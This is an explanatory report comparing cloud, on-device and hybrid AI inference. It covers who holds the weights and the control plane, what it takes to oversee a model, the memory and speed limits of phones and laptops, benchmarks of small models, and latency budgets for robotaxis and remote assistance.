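# Where AI reasoning should run: central servers, devices, or both

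## What does it mean to run AI in the cloud or on a device?

An AI model goes through two stages, usually on different machines. In training, a developer runs a large amount of data through the model and adjusts it until its outputs are good enough. In *inference*, people use the finished model, and each answer or action requires further computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from an input by applying what it learnt in training. Training a large model takes a data centre, but inference can happen in the cloud, on servers that users reach over the internet, or on a device, such as the phone, car or factory machine where someone needs the result.

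### The basic terms

Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's *weights*. Each weight sets how strongly one node of the network affects another, and together they largely determine what output the model produces for a given input. The weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

A developer can keep those files on its own servers and let customers reach the model through an app or an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. It can also publish them as an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions options in between, including gated access and access for researchers only. Publication is the only one of these choices that a developer cannot reverse. Open weights are not quite the same as open source,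 which usually covers other components too, such as code and training data, although people disagree about which of them must be public.

The size of a model's files determines which machines can run it. AFM 3 Core, the smaller of the two language models that Apple builds for its own devices, has 3 billion parameters (learned numbers, nearly all of them weights). At 16 bits per number, a model of that size needs about 6 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a phone that also runs other apps. At 4 bits, it needs about 1.5 gigabytes. Storing the weights with fewer bits is called *quantisation*. The rounding discards detail, so it usually reduces quality somewhat. Developers can limit the loss by imitating the rounding during training, so that the model adapts to it. Apple reports that it used this method to compress its models substantially while keeping accuracy high.

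An *edge device* is a machine that runs a model where people use it, outside a data centre. Guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which took effect in July 2026, gives smartphones, industrial controllers, drones, autonomous vehicles and medical diagnostic devices as examples. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers normally train the model elsewhere, often on a large server, and then compress it for the device. The Canadian Centre notes that edge devices often still rely on the cloud for new versions of the model, for fallback, and for telemetry, the status reports that a device sends home. An "on-device" model therefore runs inference on the device but may still depend on a server for other functions.

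### One spoken request in three designs

Suppose someone tells a phone to write an email to the neighbours about a shared meal on Saturday. Software has to turn the speech into text, find out who the neighbours are and what they have already written about the meal, and then draft the message with a language model.

In an all-server design, the phone does little more than record speech and display the result. It sends the recording to a data centre, where one model transcribes it and another writes the email, and the server sends back the finished text. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, long handled many requests in roughly this way. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026) explains that audio the device does not process itself goes to Apple's servers, and that the phone may also send context such as contact names and a list of installed apps. The provider can use a model far too large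 for any phone and replace it for every user at once, but the system cannot write the email without a connection. Even this design usually keeps one small model on the phone to recognise the wake word, which UNDP's *Why the future of AI is also local* (2026) notes a phone can do locally.

An all-phone design runs every step on the device. A speech model writes the transcript, a search through the stored messages finds the ones about Saturday, and a compact language model drafts the email. The request needs no network, so it works in a tunnel or on a plane, and no copy of it leaves the phone. Limited memory, battery and processing power keep the models on phones much smaller than the largest ones on servers. A correction to the model also reaches the phone only with its next update.

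The third possibility is to split the work, as Apple does with the rebuilt Siri in iOS 27, released in mid-September according to Christoffel (2026) in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. All Things How's *How Much Google Gemini Is Inside Apple’s Siri AI* traces the path of a request. A component called the System Orchestrator turns the user's words into an internal prompt and selects the model or models to handle it. Requests to set a timer or switch on a light stay on the phone, while requests to write a few paragraphs go to a server. If the user asks for an email about a shared meal, the phone might attach the relevant text messages and perhaps a screenshot. The servers belong to a system called Private Cloud Compute, which Apple says processes the data only to fulfil the request and keeps none of it afterwards. Features that need a server, such as the new image tools,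 stop working in airplane mode. The rebuilt Siri is not available on iPhones in the European Union under iOS 27 (Apple, 2026).

When AI runs partly on a device and partly in the cloud, the device's owner may not be the one who decides which requests leave it. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an administrator asked whether an organisation could allow the AI features only when they run on the device. An Apple product manager replied that Apple has no such setting, though organisations can manage or turn off individual features. Apple therefore decides which requests may leave the phone.

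### Computation, weights and the control plane

Discussions of "cloud AI" and "local AI" often conflate three things: where the computation happens, who holds the weights, and who holds the *control plane*. The last term comes from network routers. Amazon Web Services' guide *Control planes and data planes* explains that a router's data plane moves packets of data according to rules that come from its control plane. For an AI model, inference corresponds to the data plane, and the control plane consists of the functions that govern the model in use: accounts, permissions, content checks, logs, updates and shutdown.

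When a chatbot runs on its developer's own servers, the developer controls all three, which is probably why people confuse them. In other arrangements, control is split between different parties.

| Arrangement | Where the computation happens | Who holds the weights | Who holds the control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its developer's servers | Data centre | The developer | Mostly the developer |
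| Robotaxi | In the car | The fleet operator | The fleet operator |
| Open model on a rented server | Data centre | Anyone who downloads them | Mostly the customer who rents the server |
| Open model on a home computer | At home | Anyone who downloads them | The computer's owner |
| Siri request to Apple's largest model | Google's data centre | Apple, on Google's machines | Apple |

A robotaxi runs its AI model on board because braking cannot wait for a distant server. The company that runs the fleet still chooses the car's software, receives reports from the car and can take it out of service. Such a car is a *managed device*, meaning that its maker or operator can update, restrict or disable the model inside it.

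An open model on a rented server is the opposite case. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for download and through Microsoft's cloud. A customer who installs one on a rented machine is using a data centre, as a ChatGPT user is, but OpenAI can't see the requests or turn the model off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government can run these models on isolated classified networks without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. The owner of the rented machine can still stop the model from running there by ending the rental.

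Apple's split design includes a third combination. Its largest model runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres because it needs more computing power than Apple's own servers can supply. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still has complete control of the software because its devices reject any server program that Apple has not cryptographically approved.

Control over an AI system can be split between a business and its model provider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares what a business controls when it builds on someone else's model. Through an API, the business controls the prompt, the context and the checks around each call, while the provider controls the weights, the updates and its own logs. If the business downloads open weights instead, it controls everything, including whether to remove the safety training, but it has to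 manage patches itself.

Possession of the weights is also a matter of degree. A phone's owner has the files of its built-in model, but the maker can lock them so that only the maker's software can use them. It is not yet clear how well such locks work. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences for on-device models. They found that about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the proposed defences dealt with the theft of intellectual property, and that many studies had found ways around the isolation meant to protect the models.

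Even someone who runs an open model at home may depend on a central company. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how such users rely on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to find the weights, convert them to a usable format and load them. This gives the site influence over which models are easy to run, though it doesn't give anyone a way to stop a copy that has already been downloaded.

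### What it takes to oversee a model

A system is *overseeable* to the extent that people can see what it does, trace its actions to a person or organisation, stop it, correct it so that faults do not recur, and enforce rules on those responsible. A developer that hosts its own model has the means to do most of this. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It loses all of these abilities over a downloaded copy. Enforcement also depends partly on regulators and courts, which handle fines and prosecutions and need evidence that often only the holder of the control plane can supply.

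It also matters who is overseeing whom. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) separates the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the user who sends requests and the person who modifies it, because any of them may evade the rules. For example, a deployer can lie about which model it is running. Ansari examined twenty ways of governing inference and found the underlying technology for fifteen already in commercial use. However, this readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user is not highly capable, and Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

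A company can have some of the five abilities without the others. Under the February 2026 policy, Apple may keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years, but it files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and has no link to the user's account. Apple can therefore see what people ask but cannot readily trace who asked it. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, but customers can arrange for it to retain nothing. OpenAI then still knows whose account it is billing, but has no stored text to examine if someone complains later.

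Oversight conflicts with privacy here because, as Ansari notes, watching individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that watching training runs does not. Private Cloud Compute favors privacy. On Google's machines it uses *confidential computing*, which processes data in protected hardware so that the server's operator cannot read it, and Apple's design gives no administrator special access to the running system. Apple may record how large a request was, which features it used and how long it took, but not what it contained. Instead of letting the operator inspect requests, the design offers *attestation*, a hardware-based cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. Outside researchers can examine the published programs, and users can export a log of the requests their device sent. These measures provide good evidence about how the system treats data, but they would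 not help anyone notice that a particular user was asking for something dangerous.

Stopping an AI system abruptly can cause harm, for example if it is driving a car through a junction. The Canadian Centre therefore asks for a safe fallback that does not rely on the AI, as well as a kill switch that works without the AI's cooperation. Correcting a system can destroy evidence, because after an update the version that caused an accident may no longer be running anywhere. For this reason, the Centre recommends that devices report digital fingerprints of their models and that operators keep tamper-resistant logs of what the AI did. In a home or clinic, these logs also record information about the people in the room.

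### Four aims in tension

Choosing where to run a model involves trading off four aims. *Safety* means that the system is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. *Monitoring* means that someone responsible can observe what it does. *Speed of response* matters because each task has a *latency budget*, the longest acceptable delay between sensing something and acting on it. *Resilience* is the ability to keep working when a network, a server or an update fails. Cost and privacy also matter, although running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, since many devices come with cloud services already switched on.

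Running inference on the device avoids the delay of sending data over a network and lets work continue through an outage. UNDP gives the example of a field worker who needs guidance in an area with weak coverage, where a cloud-only model may be slow or unavailable. The Canadian Centre lists the same advantages but also several risks. A device that works offline may receive patches late and escape oversight in the meantime, attackers can get at the hardware, and an autonomous system may act faster than a person can intervene. Running inference on a server makes it easier to monitor and fix, but adds delay and the risk of *correlated failure*, in which many machines fail at once because they share a server, a network or an update.

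Safety can favour running AI on the device or on a server. A car that waits for a server may brake too late, but a car with a fault that nobody outside can observe may repeat it the next day. For the email about Saturday's meal, a two-second delay hardly matters, and the privacy of the neighbours' messages may matter much more.

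## How capable are the models that phones and personal computers can run?

A phone can keep the email about Saturday's meal private only if a model small enough to fit on the phone can write it well. Current phones can run such a model. Longer work, such as researching a question across dozens of documents or repairing a large program, needs a bigger model or one that writes out a lot of reasoning before it answers. Both are hard to run on phones and laptops, mainly because these devices have limited memory and their chips read it slowly.

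### Memory and speed

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one:

*memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8*

A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, 13.5 GB at 4 bits and about 3.8 GB at 1.125 bits. Real files are often larger, because developers tend to keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A good 4-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB, according to *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a launch post from PrismML, which specialises in compressing models.

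The weights also share memory with the operating system, other apps and the *KV cache*, where the model stores intermediate results for every part of the conversation so far. PrismML reports that an app on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory can use only about 6 GB. Phone makers currently have little incentive to add more memory. Memory manufacturers are moving capacity to the chips that data centres use, and TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that the price of a 12 GB phone memory module rose from $30 in early 2025 to around $70 in early 2026.

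Speed depends on how fast the chip can read the weights. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A *dense* model uses all of its weights for every token, so the chip has to read the whole model from memory each time. This gives an upper limit:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights*

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second, is the main constraint on running large language models on a device, according to MacRumors (2026). The site gives 76.8 GB per second for the A19 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 17 Pro. Apple's figure for its successor, the A20 Pro in the iPhone 18 Pro, is 50 percent higher, or about 115 GB per second. Notebookcheck notes that this increase matches leaks about a memory interface 96 bits wide instead of 64. The two formulas give the following limits for the iPhone 18 Pro.

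| Dense model | Memory for the weights | Highest possible speed | Shortest time for 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 77 tokens per second | 1.1 minutes |
| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | 29 tokens per second | 2.9 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters, 1.125 bits | 3.8 GB | 30 tokens per second | 2.7 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |

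The last column matters for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes 5,000 tokens of working, the user waits almost three minutes for the first word of the answer, even on a phone that reaches its theoretical limit. Without the working, the same model could finish a 100-token reply in under four seconds.

Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a data centre's chips can read the model's weights, but these chips have far more bandwidth, and a server can use a single reading to generate the next token of many users' replies. A phone has only one user's reply to generate. On any machine, bandwidth limits prompt processing less, because the model can process many of the prompt's tokens at once.

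Developers can partly get around the limit. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides much of its network into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. All the weights still have to be stored, but the chip reads far fewer of them for each token. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast component drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. According to PrismML's model card, *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, speculative decoding makes the model 1.34 times as fast on NVIDIA hardware.

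A device can also leave part of the model in its flash storage, which is much larger than its memory but much slower. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the most extreme example, an experimental program called Colibrì that runs a 1.5-terabyte model, though slowly, on a computer with 25 GB of memory.

### Bonsai 27B on an iPhone

PrismML released Bonsai 27B on 14 July 2026 and describes it as the first model of its class to run on a phone. It is a compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the smaller of its two variants, each weight is either −1 or +1, which takes one bit. Every group of 128 weights also shares a 16-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 1.125 bits per weight. This variant takes 3.9 GB, which leaves about 2 GB of an app's memory allowance for the KV cache and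 other working data.

PrismML tested the model on 15 benchmarks and reports that the 1-bit variant, intended for phones, keeps 90 percent of the original's average score (76.1 against 85.0). Its mathematics score fell only from 95.3 to 91.7, but its score for following instructions fell from 78.4 to 65.8, and for using software tools from 80.0 to 66.0. The company writes that tool calling stays within a few points of full precision. That is roughly true of the larger variant, intended for laptops, which lost 6 points. The phone variant fails 34 percent of the tool-use tests, up from 20 percent for the original, which is a serious loss for an assistant meant to act on the user's behalf.

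The model is also slow. PrismML's white paper gives about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model that fits on an iPhone*. That is a little over half the limit of almost 20 that the bandwidth formula gives for that phone. At that speed, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take about seven and a half minutes and use around 7 percent of the battery, based on the white paper's figure of 672 tokens per percentage point of charge. The chip also begins to slow down slightly after about five minutes. If the iPhone 18 Pro reaches the same fraction of its limit, the same reasoning would take about five minutes.

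Personal computers run the same model much faster. PrismML measured up to 58 tokens per second for the larger, more accurate variant on an Apple M5 Max, a high-end laptop chip, and 134 on an NVIDIA RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card. At those speeds, 5,000 tokens take about a minute and a half on the laptop and under 40 seconds on the graphics card.

### Edge0-145B on a laptop

On 12 November 2026, Edge0 (2026), a company that builds models for local use, published the weights of a much larger model, Edge0-145B. This mixture-of-experts model has 145 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them in each step. Edge0 reports that the model runs at more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop, with a peak memory use of 29 GB.

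The design spreads the model over three kinds of storage. The most frequently used experts stay in the graphics processor's memory. A library of about 40 GB of experts sits in the computer's main memory, and another 48 GB of vocabulary data stays on the solid-state drive until the model needs it. The 29 GB figure clearly cannot include the whole 40 GB library, so it is not a reliable guide to how much memory a laptop needs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Edge0-145B*, notes that Edge0 does not specify the laptop it tested and gives a machine with 48 GB as an example.

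The reported speed of 80 tokens per second also requires a fast machine. At 4 bits each, 10 billion active parameters take up 5 GB, so reading them all for every token would require a memory bandwidth of 400 GB per second. Apple's M6 chip provides up to 170 GB per second, according to MacRumors. Edge0 reads less data by having groups of 64 experts share two large blocks of weights and by using speculative decoding. The laptop draws about 120 watts while it works, far more than a phone could supply or dissipate as heat.

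If Edge0's scores are right, the model is good enough for serious programming. The company reports a score of 86.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests an AI on long tasks in a computer's command line. However, Cornelißen points out that Edge0 produced this model's scores itself, along with most of the scores it reports for competing models.

Edge0 also has a phone model with 35 billion parameters, which the company says generates more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max using about 2.5 GB of memory. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the model would take up 4.4 GB, so a large part of it must remain in the phone's storage while it runs. Techniques like this have made parameter count a less reliable guide to whether a model will run on a device.

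### An independent test of phone models

Companies that launch a model choose which tests to publish, so comparisons by outsiders are more useful. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) describes a comparison of models for phones that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, started on 24 August 2026. A model qualifies if, after quantisation, it fits in 8 GB of memory together with the KV cache for a context of 8,000 tokens. The firm tests the compressed version that a phone would load, at 4 bits or fewer. It averages the results of five tests, which cover tool use, following instructions, factual knowledge, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The models may use up to 16,000 tokens for each question and its answer.

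Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* reports speed tests on two phones with 12 GB of memory, an iPhone 17 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. Liquid AI built the software for these tests and also makes several of the top-ranked models, the LFM series. Artificial Analysis checked the method and runs the five tests of ability itself. At launch, 33 of the 41 compressed models ran successfully on the iPhone. The table gives results for four of them, and its times cover a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a reply of 256.

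| Model | Average score | Time on the iPhone 17 Pro | Score if each answer may take one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 8.0 seconds | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 21.4 seconds | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) | 61 | More than 25 seconds | 14 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 5.7 seconds | 47 |

The last column, which applies a one-minute limit, reverses the ranking. Nanbeige4.2-3B writes 14 tokens per second on the iPhone, or about 850 in a minute, so it usually runs out of time before it reaches an answer. Qwen3.5 9B wrote 74.5 million tokens in one pass through the tests, or more than 5,000 per question. LFM2.5-8B-A1B does best under the time limit because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about a billion parameters per token. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that one minute may be closer to what phone users will tolerate, but ranks the models by the more generous limit.

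That generous limit is also unrealistic because phones often allow a context of fewer than 4,000 tokens in practice, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*. A few long emails could fill that context.

Small models are weak at factual recall because a few billion parameters cannot hold many facts. Nanbeige4.2-3B got 96 percent on the mathematics test, but the best model for factual recall answered only 15 percent of the knowledge questions correctly. LFM2.5-2.6B shares first place partly because it often declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. It did so on 79 percent of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 33 percent for Nanbeige4.2-3B. For an assistant that can look things up, declining may be more useful than recalling a few more facts.

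Artificial Analysis left out tests of long, multi-step work, such as Terminal-Bench, because nearly all small models score close to zero on them. The ability to do such work is probably the biggest practical difference between a phone model and a good laptop model.

### What Apple and Google run on the phone

Ordinary users mostly use the model that comes with their phone. Apple's smaller model, AFM 3 Core, is about the same size as the one Apple described a year earlier in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), but gives better answers. In a side-by-side comparison, Apple's own graders preferred the new model's answer on 45.6 percent of prompts and the old one's on 23.3 percent.

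The more capable Apple devices also have AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, which is too slow for swapping experts at every token, as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model would need to do. AFM 3 Core Advanced therefore selects its experts when it processes the prompt and changes them only occasionally while it generates text. Apple's uses for the model include dictation and more expressive voices.

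Apple runs three larger models on its servers, in Private Cloud Compute. One is for general use and one is for making and editing images. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and "agentic" tool use, where a model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. Apple's choice to run this kind of work on servers fits the benchmark results, since phone models do worst at it.

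Google's phone model, Gemini Nano, was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google (2026). The newest generation, Gemini Nano 4, is up to four times as fast as the previous one and uses up to 60 percent less battery. It comes in two sizes, with roughly 2 and 4 billion effective parameters. According to Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, the smaller is three times as fast as the larger, which is for complex tasks. Larger Gemini models run in data centres, so any request that needs one has to leave the phone.

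Google is moving some work onto phones. In July 2026 it gave the Pixel 10 trip planning, recipe suggestions and smart home controls that work offline, according to Android Authority's *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (2026).

Most Android phones cannot run the newest of these models. At the end of August 2026, Google listed seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4, four of its own and three Samsung foldables. Some new features, including an AI dictation tool and a widget maker, depend on that hardware (Keverenge, 2026, *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*). Gemini Intelligence, Google's wider set of AI features, needs at least the previous generation of Nano (Li, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*). Older phones have to use a server or go without these features. The June 2026 phone benchmark from MLCommons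 (2026), an industry group, reflects this range of hardware by using models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### How far local models lag behind

The *capability lag* is how long a given kind of model takes to gain a capability after the best closed model has it. Estimates vary widely by kind of model, and headlines about "open models" usually refer to models that no phone or laptop could run.

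For personal computers, the best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Using data up to August 2025, it found that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. More recent scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, allow a rough check. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 in February 2026. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size fits on one gaming card. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier in April 2025, scored 147.3, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The 6-to-12-month range therefore still looked about right in early 2026. However, the Qwen score comes from a version that Alibaba hosts, and a compressed copy on a home computer might do slightly worse.

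Models that run on phones are further behind. On the graduate-level science questions in the phone benchmark, Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67 percent in August 2026. In the figures that Epoch AI collected for the same test, the best closed models passed that level in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached 75 percent. Qwen3.5 9B, which needs more memory than an iPhone normally gives an app, scored 79 percent in one of its modes, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Phone models were therefore 18 to 20 months behind on this test. One test is weak evidence, and the gap would be wider on factual knowledge or long tasks.

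The lag is much shorter for the best open-weight models of any size. Since January 2026, they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap on Epoch's index is 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and a single date. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figure of about three months is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's average of four.

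### Why the practical gap may be larger

These lags are estimated from benchmark scores, and a small model can match an older large one's score without being as useful. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Compression adds to the problem because published scores are often for the full-precision version. Bonsai lost the most in tool use, instruction following and vision, which matter more to an assistant than competition mathematics does.

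Most scores also leave out waiting time, so a phone model that takes seven minutes to answer gets the same mark as a server that gives an equally good answer in ten seconds. Closed-model laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, as Raschka notes.

The lag behind frontier models matters little, however, for tasks that small models already do well. Transcribing speech or drafting a short email does not require a frontier model, and a phone's model needs to store fewer facts if it can search the owner's messages. The lag also differs between skills. Cybersecurity, where the lag matters most for misuse, needs separate treatment.

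The lag of three or four months applies only to people with access to server hardware. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Its weights take 550 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Even at Bonsai's 1.125 bits they would take about 155 GB, roughly 25 times the memory an iPhone allows an app to use. Speed is also a problem. The parameters used for each token take up 27.5 GB at 4 bits, so even with unlimited memory an iPhone 18 Pro would write only about four tokens per second, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take 20 minutes. Anyone who wants to use an open model of this size at a practical speed has to buy or rent a server.

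## Which decisions must be made on the device, and which can be sent to a server?

A phone can send a request to a larger model on a server whenever the user can wait for the reply. A car or robot often needs an answer sooner, because its surroundings change while the data is in transit. How quickly a task needs a response therefore limits how much of the work can be done on a server.

### Where the time goes

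The delay of a remote decision is the sum of six parts:

*total delay = sensing + upload + queueing + inference + download + action*

| Stage | What takes the time | Does an on-device model avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves up to 33 milliseconds between them | No |
| Upload | The device sends images, sound or text over the network | Yes |
| Queueing | The request waits until the server has a free chip | Mostly, though other programs may compete for the device's chip |
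| Inference | The model computes its output | No, and a small chip may need longer |
| Download | The reply travels back | Yes |
| Action | Brakes build up pressure or motors start to turn | No |

A model on the device can respond before a faster model on a server, as long as its extra inference time is less than the time needed to upload the request, wait in the server's queue and download the result.

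Uploading can take much longer than downloading. Motional, a robotaxi company, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from the car to its remote staff and 80 milliseconds in the other direction, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. This is probably because the car sends video and receives a short instruction. A 1-megabyte image takes 400 milliseconds to send at 20 megabits per second. Compressing it to a tenth of the size cuts that to 40 milliseconds but leaves the server with less detail.

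Distance sets a minimum delay that no engineering can remove. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to every round trip.

A car moving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 metres during a 150-millisecond round trip to a server. If it must wait for the server's reply before braking, it needs an extra 4.5 metres to stop. Suppose the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and would have stopped just short of an obstacle with an immediate response. With the delay, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 7 × 4.5) ≈ 8 metres per second, or about 29 km/h.

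Robots can have even less time. A controller that sends new commands to a robot's motors 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each step. A reply that takes 150 milliseconds arrives more than seven steps after the robot needed it. The round trip to a server 1,000 kilometres away would take half of the 20 milliseconds, not counting the time the model needs to compute.

### Why the slowest responses matter most

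An average can hide the delays that cause accidents. Suppose that 99 responses out of 100 take 100 milliseconds and one takes 2 seconds. The average is 119 milliseconds. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels less than 4 metres in that time, but 60 metres during the slow response. If the car needs ten responses a second, a delay this long would occur about every ten seconds. For a robot that needs 50 a second, it would occur about every two seconds. Engineers therefore look at the 99th percentile, the delay that only the slowest one per cent of responses exceed.

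The slowest responses also matter in long office tasks. If an assistant makes 100 server calls in sequence, the chance that at least one falls in the slowest 1 percent is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This assumes that slow responses occur independently, but a weak signal or a crowded server usually slows several in a row. Delays are then rarer but longer, which is worse for a moving machine.

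Some companies in the Markey investigation gave a worst-case delay as well as a typical one. The table adds the distance a car at 30 metres per second covers during the delay. A dash means *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Distance | Worst delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 3–4.2 m | 500 ms | 15 m |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | 4.5 m | — | — |
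| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | 7.5 m | — | — |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 6 m | — | — |
| Motional, car to staff | 300 ms | 9 m | — | — |
| Zoox | — | — | 333 ms | 10 m |

May Mobility has one of the shortest typical delays, but its worst-case delay is at least three and a half times its typical one. Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure. A network can also drop out, so the delay has no upper limit. The safe approach is to design the machine so that no urgent action depends on a reply over the network.

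### Cars that drive themselves and request advice

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles can carry out every driving task safely without remote help. The model that steers and brakes runs on board, and people provide *remote assistance*, meaning they advise the vehicle from elsewhere without continuously driving it.

The on-board model can do some reasoning. In October 2025 Nvidia described Alpamayo-R1, a model that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Nvidia measured a latency of 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 3 metres. The model can respond this quickly because its explanations are short, whereas a phone's reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Alpamayo 1, the version Nvidia released with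 open weights in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters. Nvidia presents it mainly as a teacher model that carmakers can use to train smaller models for their vehicles. The road tests therefore show that on-board reasoning is feasible, but production cars may not carry a model this large.

According to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, if one of Aurora's driverless trucks requests help and nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The industry calls the result a *minimal risk condition*, the stable state, such as a safe stop, that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue.

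Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, described its normal procedure in its reply to the senator. When a situation is ambiguous, the on-board system sends a request, which software assigns to an agent with the right certification. The agent may check whether the car is empty or clean, answer a question about the scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. The on-board system checks any advice it receives against current conditions and may accept, delay or reject it. In one example, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before following the suggested route. The exchange takes a few seconds on average, which is far too slow for avoiding a collision.

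This arrangement needs few people. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, even if no agent is ever idle. Outsiders have to rely on estimates like this because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. The ratio works only if few cars need help at once, but many did when a power cut in San Francisco left them stopped at dark traffic lights.

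Waymo and Senator Markey's office disagree about whether it matters that half of the agents work in the Philippines. Waymo argues that distance matters much less than the network route, and notes that its American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The senator's office points out that the median delay is two-thirds longer for the overseas centres. Both points are sound. A thousand miles of fibre adds only about 8 milliseconds, so distance hardly matters within the United States. The roughly 12,000 kilometres between Arizona and the Philippines add about 60 milliseconds, more than half of the difference. But an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to advice that takes a person several seconds to give.

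Delay would matter much more if people drove the cars remotely. The senator's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, though it found no research or federal standard on how much delay remote assistance can tolerate. Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort, but said in its reply that the car must be stationary at the start and go no faster than 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, compared with 9 metres at 30 metres per second. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

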